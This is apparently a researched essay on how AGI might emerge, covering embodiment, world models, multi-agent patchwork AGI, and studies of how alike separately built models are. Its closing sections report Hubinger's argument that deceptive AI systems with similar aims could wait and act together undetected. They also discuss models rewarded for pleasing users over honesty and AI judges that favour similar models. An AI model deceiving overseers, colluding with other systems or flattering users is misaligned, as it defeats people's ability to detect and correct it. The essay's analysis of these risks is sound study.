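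Goertzel took a more moderate position in 2004, calling embodiment "valuable but not necessary". He thought it would make an AI much easier to teach. A system that has seen, held and smelled apples picks up thousands of facts about them that nobody would bother to write down. The meanings of small words such as "in" are even harder to spell out. Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, listed 14 senses of "in" and, in Goertzel's view, still missed its essential meaning. He also thought that moving around in space gives a mind practice with relationships that it can then apply to abstract ones such as "because".

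Goertzel expected teaching through conversation alone to be painfully slow. Learning common sense from the internet seemed circular to him, because a system would need common sense to understand the text. Language models have largely avoided this problem by learning common sense and how to understand text together, from huge amounts of text. The developmental form of the argument is therefore wrong that a system needs a body to learn intellectual work, but it may still be right that a body makes learning more efficient. Models read far more than any person does, and having a body may be part of the reason people can learn from so little. The head start people get from evolution could be another part, and comparing a child with a language model doesn't show how much each contributes.

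The developmental form also depends on what counts as a body. Tan and Jaiswal include virtual bodies. Paolo and colleagues count as embodied anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from the results, such as an intelligent router in a telephone network. They consider systems that recommend social media posts closer to embodiment than language models are, because recommendation systems learn almost entirely from how users respond.

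By that standard, a coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and learns from it comes close to having a body. The claim then becomes that general intelligence has to learn by acting, and to keep learning. This is plausible, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that nobody had yet solved continual learning, in which a system goes on learning after its initial training. But this version of the claim gives no particular reason to expect robots.

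Goertzel preferred what he called a post-embodied mind, which has one or more bodies but also has knowledge that did not come from them. A language model that controls a robot would fit this description, even though it acquired its knowledge before it had a body.

### Whether only physical action would prove it

Tan and Jaiswal's evidential argument starts from the lack of an agreed test for AGI. Neither superhuman play at chess and Go nor broad knowledge of law, mathematics and programming convinced people that AGI had arrived. They thought text-based tests of common sense would convince some people, but that most discerning researchers wouldn't be convinced until a robot had coped with live, uncontrolled situations for an extended period. Their benchmark is a young child, who would fail a bar exam but gets through the day without anyone rebooting or retraining her.

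Ruling out three kinds of evidence doesn't prove that only a fourth remains. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* describes an alternative from Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. His "Einstein test" is whether an AI trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity. Passing would be very strong evidence of scientific creativity and wouldn't require a body, but it would be weak evidence of broad ability.

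The argument has held up better as a forecast of expert opinion. Jensen Huang did not treat a robot as a requirement when he declared that AGI had arrived, but LeCun cited the limits of robots in response to November's claims of superintelligence.

The argument is also right that the physical world is a demanding test. It is unpredictable and never repeats itself exactly, so a system can't pass by memorising answers. But a software agent that ran a company for a year, with real customers and suppliers, would face many of the same difficulties. The evidential form of the argument is therefore a good reason to run long, unscripted trials. These trials need a robot only when the claim being tested includes physical work.

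### World models as a rival to language models

LeCun thinks language models are missing something, but what he wants to add isn't necessarily a body. Tan and Jaiswal noticed that his work on the subject hardly mentions embodiment. He wants AI to plan with a world model, which has this basic form:

next state = f(current state, action)

Suppose a robot has to push a cup until it is 2 cm from the edge of a table. The cup starts 10 cm from the edge, and the robot's model predicts that each push will move it 4 cm. Two pushes would leave the cup in the right place, and a third would send it over the edge. The robot can therefore choose two pushes before trying any. LeCun calls this search for actions whose predicted result matches a goal "planning".

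According to LeCun, a pure language model does no such search and only produces one word after another. He acknowledges that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he considers a very primitive form of search. His criticism therefore applies less directly to these systems.

His other objection is about what a model should predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but there is no practical way to do this for every possible next frame of a video. If the cup falls, anyone can predict that the floor will get wet, even though no one can predict where each drop of coffee will land.

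LeCun's proposed solution is a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). One network, the encoder, turns observations into a simpler description, and another network predicts the next description. Training pushes the encoder to keep as much information as it can while leaving out what is unpredictable. The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the encoder gives the same description of everything, so the predictions are always correct but contain no information. LeCun compares a good description to the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without specifying the position of each molecule.

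If LeCun is right, more text and computing power won't be enough, and developers will have to build a separate line of systems with a different training objective. He expects this to take several conceptual breakthroughs. Like Brin, he has a stake in the outcome. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is his term for what he wants to build.

Google uses the term "world model" differently. Brin described world models as basically video models, and Google trains Gemini Omni the same way as its other Gemini models. It calls another system, Genie 4, a "key stepping stone" to AGI. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean an AI understands the real one. LeCun's objection to predicting every detail also applies to models that generate video. The disagreement is therefore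 more about whether the methods that produced language models can produce a world model than about whether AI needs one.

Hassabis is somewhere between the two. Fortune (2026) reported that he and LeCun both said at Davos in January that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis was more precise in an interview with Kantrowitz that week. He thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, but he was sure that large foundation models (the broad category that includes language models) would be a key component. He rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

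Hassabis thinks a world model could become one part of a larger general system, while LeCun thinks systems built around world models could eventually replace those built around language. Either outcome could leave a single dominant kind of AGI. Two kinds would last only if each kept a clear advantage, for example if language models stayed ahead at office work while JEPA systems were much better at controlling robots.

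## The case for AGI as a group of specialised systems

Hassabis and LeCun disagree about which design will lead to AGI, but both have a single system in mind. Other researchers think general ability could first appear in a network of AI agents that pass work to one another, even if every agent has large gaps in its abilities. The network could include a language model, a robot controller and a planner built around a world model, so these researchers don't have to predict which design will succeed.

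### Drexler's services model

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the best-known early version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called it comprehensive AI services. He uses "service" to mean an AI system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Tomašev and colleagues credit him with arguing that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many such services than from one monolithic agent.

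A fixed set of AI services couldn't be general, because people keep needing new things done. Drexler therefore treated the development of new services as a service too. If AI systems could gather the data for a new system, train it and test it, a customer with an unfamiliar task could order a system to do it. The collection could then take on almost any task, even though each system in it stayed specialised and one built for translation would never learn chemistry. AI research could also speed up in this way without any one system rewriting itself.

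Drexler argued against picturing superintelligence as a single agent with its own long-term goals. He accepted that people could build such an agent, but thought they could get the same benefits without one. His forecast has proved only partly right. Companies sell AI as a service, and developers use AI to develop more AI. But he was writing before large language models were widely useful, and one such model can now translate, write programs and answer legal questions without anyone developing a separate service for each.

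### How a patchwork could become general

Tomašev and colleagues adapted the idea to AI agents. They start from the observation that current models can reason at PhD level on hard problems but make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. If different agents fail at different tasks, a group of them might handle them all.

Agents can differ even when they run on the same model, because developers give them different tools and scaffolding (the code that controls the order of an agent's steps). Scaffolding for one field builds in knowledge of the field and forces the agent to use that field's methods of reasoning. This can make the agent worse at tasks outside the field, so specialists may emerge without anyone training a specialised model.

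Tomašev and colleagues' main example is a financial report. Agent A plans the work and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A writes the summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent can.

Bullard (2025), in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, proposes studying such groups as coalitional skill games. In the standard version of these games, every agent has a set of skills and every task requires a set of skills:

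group G can do task t if S(t) ⊆ the union of S(a) over all agents a in G

S(t) is the set of skills the task requires, and S(a) is the set that agent a has. If the report requires planning, searching, extraction and coding, and each of the four agents has one of these skills, then only the full group can produce it. But a fifth agent with all four skills could write the report without the others. In this example, the skills depend mostly on which tools an agent may use, so a developer could create the fifth agent by giving one capable model a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code.

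The next requirement is routing, which means sending each task to the agent with the best skills or tools for it. If no agent is good enough, the group can split the task, restate it or have several agents work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could arrive suddenly if someone introduced a much better orchestrator (the agent that assigns the work). They also think it could emerge without a central orchestrator, with agents finding one another and buying the skills they lack.

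Agents can only do this if they can communicate. Tomašev and colleagues cite two shared standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, that help agents discover and combine skills. They think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse. If it costs almost nothing, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it. They also warn that the network might grow slowly for years before it speeds up, because companies often become less productive at first while they reorganise around a new technology, as happened with electricity.

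The economic reason to expect specialists is that frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This creates demand for many narrow agents and for software that routes tasks among them.

People could fill the remaining gaps, especially in physical work, provided the agents stay in charge. Tomašev and colleagues admit that without this condition the idea could become trivial, since almost any AI might count as general if a person did whatever it couldn't. A company whose managers use AI agents would not meet the condition. A software network that directed people's work could act in the physical world long before anyone built a capable robot.

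### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork of specialised systems might have no developer and no release date. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice at first if such a patchwork became an AGI. They propose treating a network as an AGI if it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains to count as general.

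Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the most complex tasks that the best groups of agents complete, and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores". If the change is gradual, the rate of growth may be more informative than any threshold.

The main criterion needs a fair comparison. A team with ten times the computing budget of a single agent may solve more tasks simply because it does more work. A better test would give one agent the same tools and budget as the whole team. A second test would replace every specialist with a copy of the best general model. If the original team did better than the copies, its specialists would be contributing something that the general model lacked. Clusters of agents that exchange many messages are weaker evidence,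 because agents can do this without achieving anything.

### Intelligence as something social

The patchwork hypothesis doesn't depend on any theory of what intelligence is, but *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) offers one. The essay, also published in *Science*, argues that intelligence has always been social and isn't a single quantity. This view is close to the pluralists', though it is based more on groups than on niches.

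Evans and colleagues draw their evidence from history. They write that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, and that language then let people build on knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored some of that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the wider economy, but the accounting system worked anyway. They expect AI to continue this sequence through "centaurs", changing combinations of people and agents. An agent with a hard problem might also create copies of itself, give each a part of the problem and combine the results.

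The history shows that groups can do what individuals can't, which few realists would deny, but this history is less useful for predicting how AI will develop. People had to form groups because a human brain can't grow much larger, copy its memories or read every book, whereas a developer can give a model more parameters, more data and more time to think. Some AI systems may still work best in groups, but not necessarily for the reasons people formed theirs.

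In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) compare the formation of agent societies with the evolution of multicellular life and suggest that AGI may arrive through such societies instead of as one general-purpose mind. According to Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, they write that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude" of models, memories and tools. They claim that a network's intelligence lies largely in its rules and procedures, and that a good orchestration harness can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Agüera y Arcas has also said that AGI came with the first large language models, so he presumably means a more demanding kind of AGI here.

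Marvin Minsky proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind is itself a society, in which intelligence emerges when many simple processes, none of which can think, combine in the right way. *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) returned to his theory after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The processes Minsky described were parts of one mind, though, so his theory is compatible with an AGI that is a single model.

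Genewein and colleagues consider a later stage, when the members of the group are already AGIs, and ask whether many of them together could amount to superintelligence. They compare such a group to a research institution that solves problems no single expert could. An AI collective might need less hierarchy than a human one, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. This argument could be right even if the patchwork hypothesis is wrong, since it allows a single model to become general first.

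### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues rely heavily on an experiment that two of them helped to run, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The experiment investigated whether they do better only because they think for longer, or also because their reasoning resembles a discussion.

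Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. They used another AI model to search each chain of thought for four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting views against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, they found questions and answers about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The gap was 21 points for shifts of perspective and 19 for reconciliation. DeepSeek-R1 also showed most of these behaviours more often on harder problems.

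In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions and one who recalled similar reactions. DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem in a single voice and got it wrong. Kim and colleagues checked whether the judging model could tell voices apart by testing it on human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. The exact number of voices in a chain of thought is therefore uncertain, even if "voices" is the right description.

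The differences between models could still be a side effect of better training, so Kim and colleagues also intervened directly in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal pattern of activity that often accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles that required combining numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common.

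The result doesn't show that discussion caused the improvement. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work and back out of dead ends more often, which would help on these puzzles whether or not the reasoning resembled a conversation. When Kim and colleagues suppressed the pattern, all four conversational behaviours became less common, yet accuracy fell only to 23.8%. Accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher when they strengthened a random conversational pattern than when they strengthened a random non-conversational one. A small part of the benefit may come from conversation in general, and much more from whatever this particular pattern does.

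When Kim and colleagues also trained small models with rewards only for correct answers and a required format, the models began to question themselves and shift perspective. Models that first practised on conversational examples improved faster than those that practised on monologues, particularly early in training. This supports the claim that self-questioning is useful, at least for models of about 3 billion parameters.

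Evans and colleagues go further and write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. But the direct intervention tested only one small model on one kind of arithmetic puzzle, which is too little evidence for so broad a claim. The study arguably counts against them on whether AGI will be a group, because all the voices came from one set of parameters. If one model can play both sceptic and specialist, developers have less reason to build a separate system for each role.

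### Where teams win and lose

Better evidence comes from giving the same task to a team and to a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with comparable tools and computing budgets. Agents in the first kind of team worked independently, those in the second reported to a coordinator, those in the third talked to one another directly, and those in the fourth reported to a coordinator and also talked to one another.

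Teams did best on financial analysis, which is encouraging for Tomašev and colleagues because they use the same example. Different agents can study sales, costs and competitors at the same time, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on a planning task in a Minecraft-like world, where each step changes what is possible next. Coordination also hurt performance on tasks that required many tools, because it used up part of the budget. Mistakes compounded more among agents working independently than among agents with a coordinator. Teams helped less when the single agent was already good at the task.

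When a task's steps must happen in order, dividing them among agents can make the result less reliable, because each handover can introduce errors. Suppose a job has four such steps, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. A single agent finishes correctly about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If four agents do one step each, the work changes hands three times. If each handover also has a 5% chance of losing something important, the success rate falls to about 70% (0.95⁷). To match the single agent, the team would have to be noticeably better at the individual steps.

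Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of finding a proof that a computer can check. Ten independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Copies of a model tend to get stuck in the same places, so the actual rate would be lower, but the gain could still be large. None of this gain comes from specialisation, because all ten agents are doing the same thing.

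Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish two benefits of human groups, working in parallel and having different skills, and say that today's AI groups often gain only the first. They describe the specialisation in these groups as "often superficial", because operators usually just give copies of a general model different instructions. They consider it an open question how far a group of near-identical language models can become more intelligent than its members. They also note that larger teams may finish sooner but use more computation in total.

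Teams therefore help with work that divides into separate parts or that a computer can check. But most such experiments, including those on financial analysis, mainly use teams of similar general models. They show that a group can do more than a single agent, but provide much less evidence about whether the group needs different kinds of AI.

### Whether specialists would last

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI groups to coordinate better than human ones, in part because the agents may be copies of a single model, which would reduce conflicts of aims. But copies also have the same strengths and weaknesses, apart from what their tools, instructions and memories add. More similar agents are easier to coordinate but can fill fewer gaps for one another, which partly undermines the case for AGI as a group of specialised systems.

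A supporter can reply that people are born with similar brains and still become surgeons and plumbers. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. But a model, unlike a surgeon, can change roles as soon as it receives new instructions. Lasting specialists would be more likely if agents kept learning from their work after deployment. If one copy of a model then spent a year on tax law and another spent it on chemistry, the two might differ as much as two people do.

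Rapidly falling prices pose a different problem for the cost argument. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least 4 a year. For example, a company might have 1,000 tasks. A general model could do any of them for $1, while specialists could do 900 of them for $0.10 each and leave the rest to the general model. Sending each task to the right system and checking the result would cost another $0.05.

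| Situation | General model alone | Specialists with a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Today's prices | $1,000 | $240 |
| Model prices fall 20-fold, coordination costs don't | $50 | $59.50 |
| Both fall 20-fold | $50 | $12 |

If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, a 20-fold fall takes a little over two years. Whether the specialists remain worthwhile depends mostly on the cost of coordination. If AI does the routing and checking, that cost should fall too, and the specialists keep their advantage. If people have to check the work or maintain the connections between systems, it may not fall. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists could stay slightly cheaper even if frontier models became much less expensive. Genewein and colleagues mention that more advanced models might need much more computing power, which would keep cheap alternatives attractive for routine work.

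Even if the specialists stay cheaper, their lower cost explains only why an economy would use many kinds of agent, not why general ability would appear in the network first. In the example, the general model can already do all 1,000 tasks, so AGI would exist in one model even if no one could afford to use it for everything.

Supporters have a better argument for the claim about timing. A network that contains the best single model can send every task to that model, so it should do at least as well as the model alone unless coordination makes it perform worse. If other agents in the network can do even one thing the model can't, the network will do better. A group is therefore likely to reach any given level of ability before a single model does, or at the same time. A lead of a few months would hardly matter, but a lead of ten years would mean a long period in which only networks were general.

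Recent progress suggests that groups of systems have a shorter lead over single models than Tomašev and colleagues had reason to expect. In describing the limits of single agents, they wrote that most models could handle software tasks that take a skilled person less than 3 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, put the length of task that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time at 16 hours or more. This covers only software work, and single models could still have gaps elsewhere that take much longer to close. Physical skill is the most obvious candidate, since a language model alone can't do physical work, while a network can already hire a person or rent a robot.

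## Whether separately built systems turn out alike

Specialist systems can fill one another's gaps only if they differ, so it matters whether five companies would build different kinds of AGI or the same kind. Comparing separately built systems also tests the realists' prediction that capable models become more alike as they improve.

Researchers have compared how models represent information, which mistakes they share, and what they write when a question has no single right answer.

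### Why models converge or differ

Most developers of language models train transformers on similar text, much of it from the internet, and some may buy data from the same suppliers. If text written by one company's model ends up online, other companies may train on it by accident. Some developers also deliberately train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Shared hardware also makes systems more alike, because designs that run well on the available chips are more likely to succeed.

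*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives three more reasons why separate systems might turn out alike, which would apply even if developers never copied one another. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than a model that does only one. A larger model is more likely to find the best of them. And neural networks' preference for simple patterns narrows the choice further.

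These reasons apply to general systems. Huh and colleagues accept that a program for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane might have little in common. They add that robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because slow, expensive hardware limits the amount and variety of training data. Robots with different sensors and limbs may therefore stay less alike than chat systems, though that depends on how well skills carry over between bodies.

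Developers can also make their models differ. After the initial training, each company rewards the behavior it wants, and companies have different policies on matters such as medical advice. Some also have private data, such as a carmaker's driving records. A narrower training goal can also make models less alike. CLIP was trained on images and their captions, and its representations of images matched those of language models unusually well, but the match weakened after further training to sort images into categories.

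### Likeness inside the models

A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. The numbers from two models can't be compared directly, because each model has its own internal coordinates. Researchers can compare which inputs each model treats as similar, though, and Huh and colleagues did this by counting shared neighbours:

alignment = the average, over all inputs, of (nearest neighbours the two models have in common ÷ k)

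Here k is the number of neighbours considered for each input. Suppose k is 3 and the input is a photograph of a beach. One model places it closest to photographs of a lake, a dune and a sailing boat, and the other places it closest to the lake, the dune and a car park. Two of the three neighbours match, so the score for this photograph is 0.67. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model a picture and the language model its caption.

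Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training goals and data. The models that did well on a wide set of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weaker models did. Better language models also had internal representations closer to those of the vision models, even though many of the vision models had never been trained on text. The researchers suggested that all these models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named the "platonic representation" after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

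The highest alignment between language and vision was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong or weak. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected score for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared for each input and n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, for example, this would be 0.01. A score of 0.16 would then be far above chance, but the models would still disagree about most neighbours.

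Gröger and colleagues also found that large models can look more alike than they are, for two reasons. Many measures compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once, and these give higher scores to models that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even when the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A lucky match is more likely when models have more layers, because two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

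To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that a beach in one model might be compared with a lorry in the other. They repeated the whole comparison on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually produced. The apparent convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappeared. Vision and language models still placed the same inputs close together, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

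This leaves a weaker form of the original claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Because the trend depends on the choice of measure, it gives the realists modest support.

Others accept that representations align but doubt the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the "reality" in the original argument is a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation and so can't be what representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations alone can't establish what a representation is about, and that researchers should also study how models use their representations in tasks.

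Predictions about AGI depend partly on why models are alike. If they are alike because they were all trained on the same internet data, a company could build a different kind of system by using different data. If they are alike because the world has a structure that any capable system must learn, private data would make much less difference. The experiments so far don't show which explanation is right, since pictures and captions from the internet come from the same human culture.

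### Mistakes in common

Capable models agree on most questions because they get them right. Shared mistakes are better evidence that the models are alike, because there are usually several ways to be wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered incorrectly, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. They used the answers on two public leaderboards:

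| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm after adjusting for other features. The results also imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on more of their shared mistakes than two average models would, by about 13 percentage points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face. Buying from a second company may therefore add less variety than a customer expects, especially if both companies sell very accurate models.

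Some pairs of models may also have a common origin that outsiders don't know about. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement on all questions and then subtracted what chance would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so high agreement between accurate models proves little. If each question has m options, a simplified version of the measure is:

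expected agreement = (a₁ × a₂) + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (m − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The accuracies of the two models are a₁ and a₂. The first part of the expected agreement is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. A similarity of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

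Suppose two models answer ten questions with four options each:

| Questions | Model A | Model B | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | No |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | No |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes, the same wrong option |

Both models are right on seven questions and they agree on eight, so the observed agreement is 0.8.

Expected agreement: (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3) = 0.52

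Similarity: (0.8 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

If the models had chosen different wrong options on questions 9 and 10, the observed agreement would be 0.6 and the similarity would fall to 0.17. An older measure, error consistency, would give 0.52 in both cases, because it depends only on whether each model was right or wrong.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which had been further trained to follow requests. Switching from transformers to another architecture, Mamba, did not seem enough to make models differ.

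Correcting for chance doesn't rule out every innocent explanation for shared mistakes. Both studies assume that independent models would be equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, but a common misconception can lead people and models to the same one. An error in the answer key can also make two models that both gave the right answer appear to share a mistake. Such errors could become a larger problem as models improve and make fewer real mistakes. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained their trend and found that difficulty had only a slight effect, but a comparison with the mistakes of well-informed people would be more convincing. The models in both studies also date from early 2025 or before, so we don't know whether the trend has continued.

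Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to show how similarity between models could affect people. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). Shared mistakes don't account for the whole gap, since all the firms had the same job description and some applicants may have been a poor fit.

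### Answers to open-ended questions

Models that make the same mistakes on exams could still give different answers to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this on 100 requests with no single right answer, chosen from a larger set people had sent to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to score how similar each pair of answers was, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

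The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers shared wording. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data and contamination with AI-written text as possible causes, but tested neither.

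Any two answers to the same request will have a lot in common, so a score of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues had found between models. The original results had looked more dramatic because they were compared with answers to unrelated requests, which scored only about 0.11. Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

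Some similarity remained. Pairs of answers to the same request in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas in the new study. But the original figure came from repeated answers by the same model, so it is weaker evidence about models from different companies.

The best-known example in the original study was a request for a metaphor about time, and the answers seemed to fall into two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant idea, the river, which appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and many rare ones. Weavers appeared in 13.6%. Of the twelve topics they tested, time was also among those with the least varied answers.

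If three companies' models mostly choose the same metaphor, they have similar habits, but they may be reproducing a human preference, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but gave up because they suspected that most of the people they recruited online had used AI. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did include people and found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

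Instructions can change these habits somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. At least some of the likeness therefore comes from the models' default behavior, not from an inability to answer differently.

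### Would the first AGIs share their alignment?

These experiments compare what models know and write. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a stronger prediction about models' aims, that the first advanced AI systems would be either nearly all well aligned or nearly all misaligned.

His argument is mainly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer will adapt copies for new tasks instead of starting again. Most other organisations will rent or buy a copy for the same reason. A rival that does train its own system, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI, will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will use the first systems to help build the next ones, and this could pass on both good and bad alignment. Smaller and more reckless developers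 will eventually catch up with the first AGI, but by then the leading systems will be much more capable.

If Hubinger is right, well-aligned and misaligned AIs of similar strength would seldom exist at the same time, so alliances of people and well-aligned AIs would rarely face misaligned AIs as strong as their own. Aligning the first system would be especially important. Hubinger also thought there might be no early warning, since deceptive systems with similar aims could wait and act together.

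The first part of his prediction was only partly right. Many businesses rent models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train their own, so no single original system has supplied the whole market. The three companies' methods are similar enough that his point about copying remains plausible.

Critics objected at the time that similar algorithms don't guarantee similar alignment. Developers might use the same basic method but adapt their systems with very different data, which could determine how the systems behave. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, adapting it to a task mostly changes which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. That could be true of a model whose aims are already stable, but it is less convincing if adapting a model can still give it new aims. One critic agreed that alignment would probably be similar across systems, but expected this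 to happen because people would work to make all of them safe.

Another objection is that the greatest variety in alignment might come early, when Hubinger expects the least. As long as nobody knows how to align an AGI, developers have a reason to try different approaches. They would copy one another most after somebody had found an approach that worked, or appeared to work.

Critics also doubted that similar systems would cooperate easily or hide their aims successfully. People are very similar and still fail to reach agreements, and even identical systems can conflict if each wants to benefit its own owner. A deceptive system might be too incompetent to avoid detection, which would warn people however similar the other systems were.

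### From shared errors to shared aims

None of the experiments on shared mistakes measured whether the models also shared goals, and models can share one without the other. Copies of one model share its mistakes even when they pursue opposite goals for rival firms. Models with different gaps in their knowledge could share an unwanted goal, for example if their developers had all rewarded them for pleasing users more than for telling the truth.

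Systems with different owners make similar mistakes, so separate ownership is weak evidence of independence. The causes of those mistakes could also affect the systems' aims, especially if developers use AI judges to decide which behaviour to reward. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. If several companies' judges all missed the same kind of bad conduct, those companies could all end up rewarding it.

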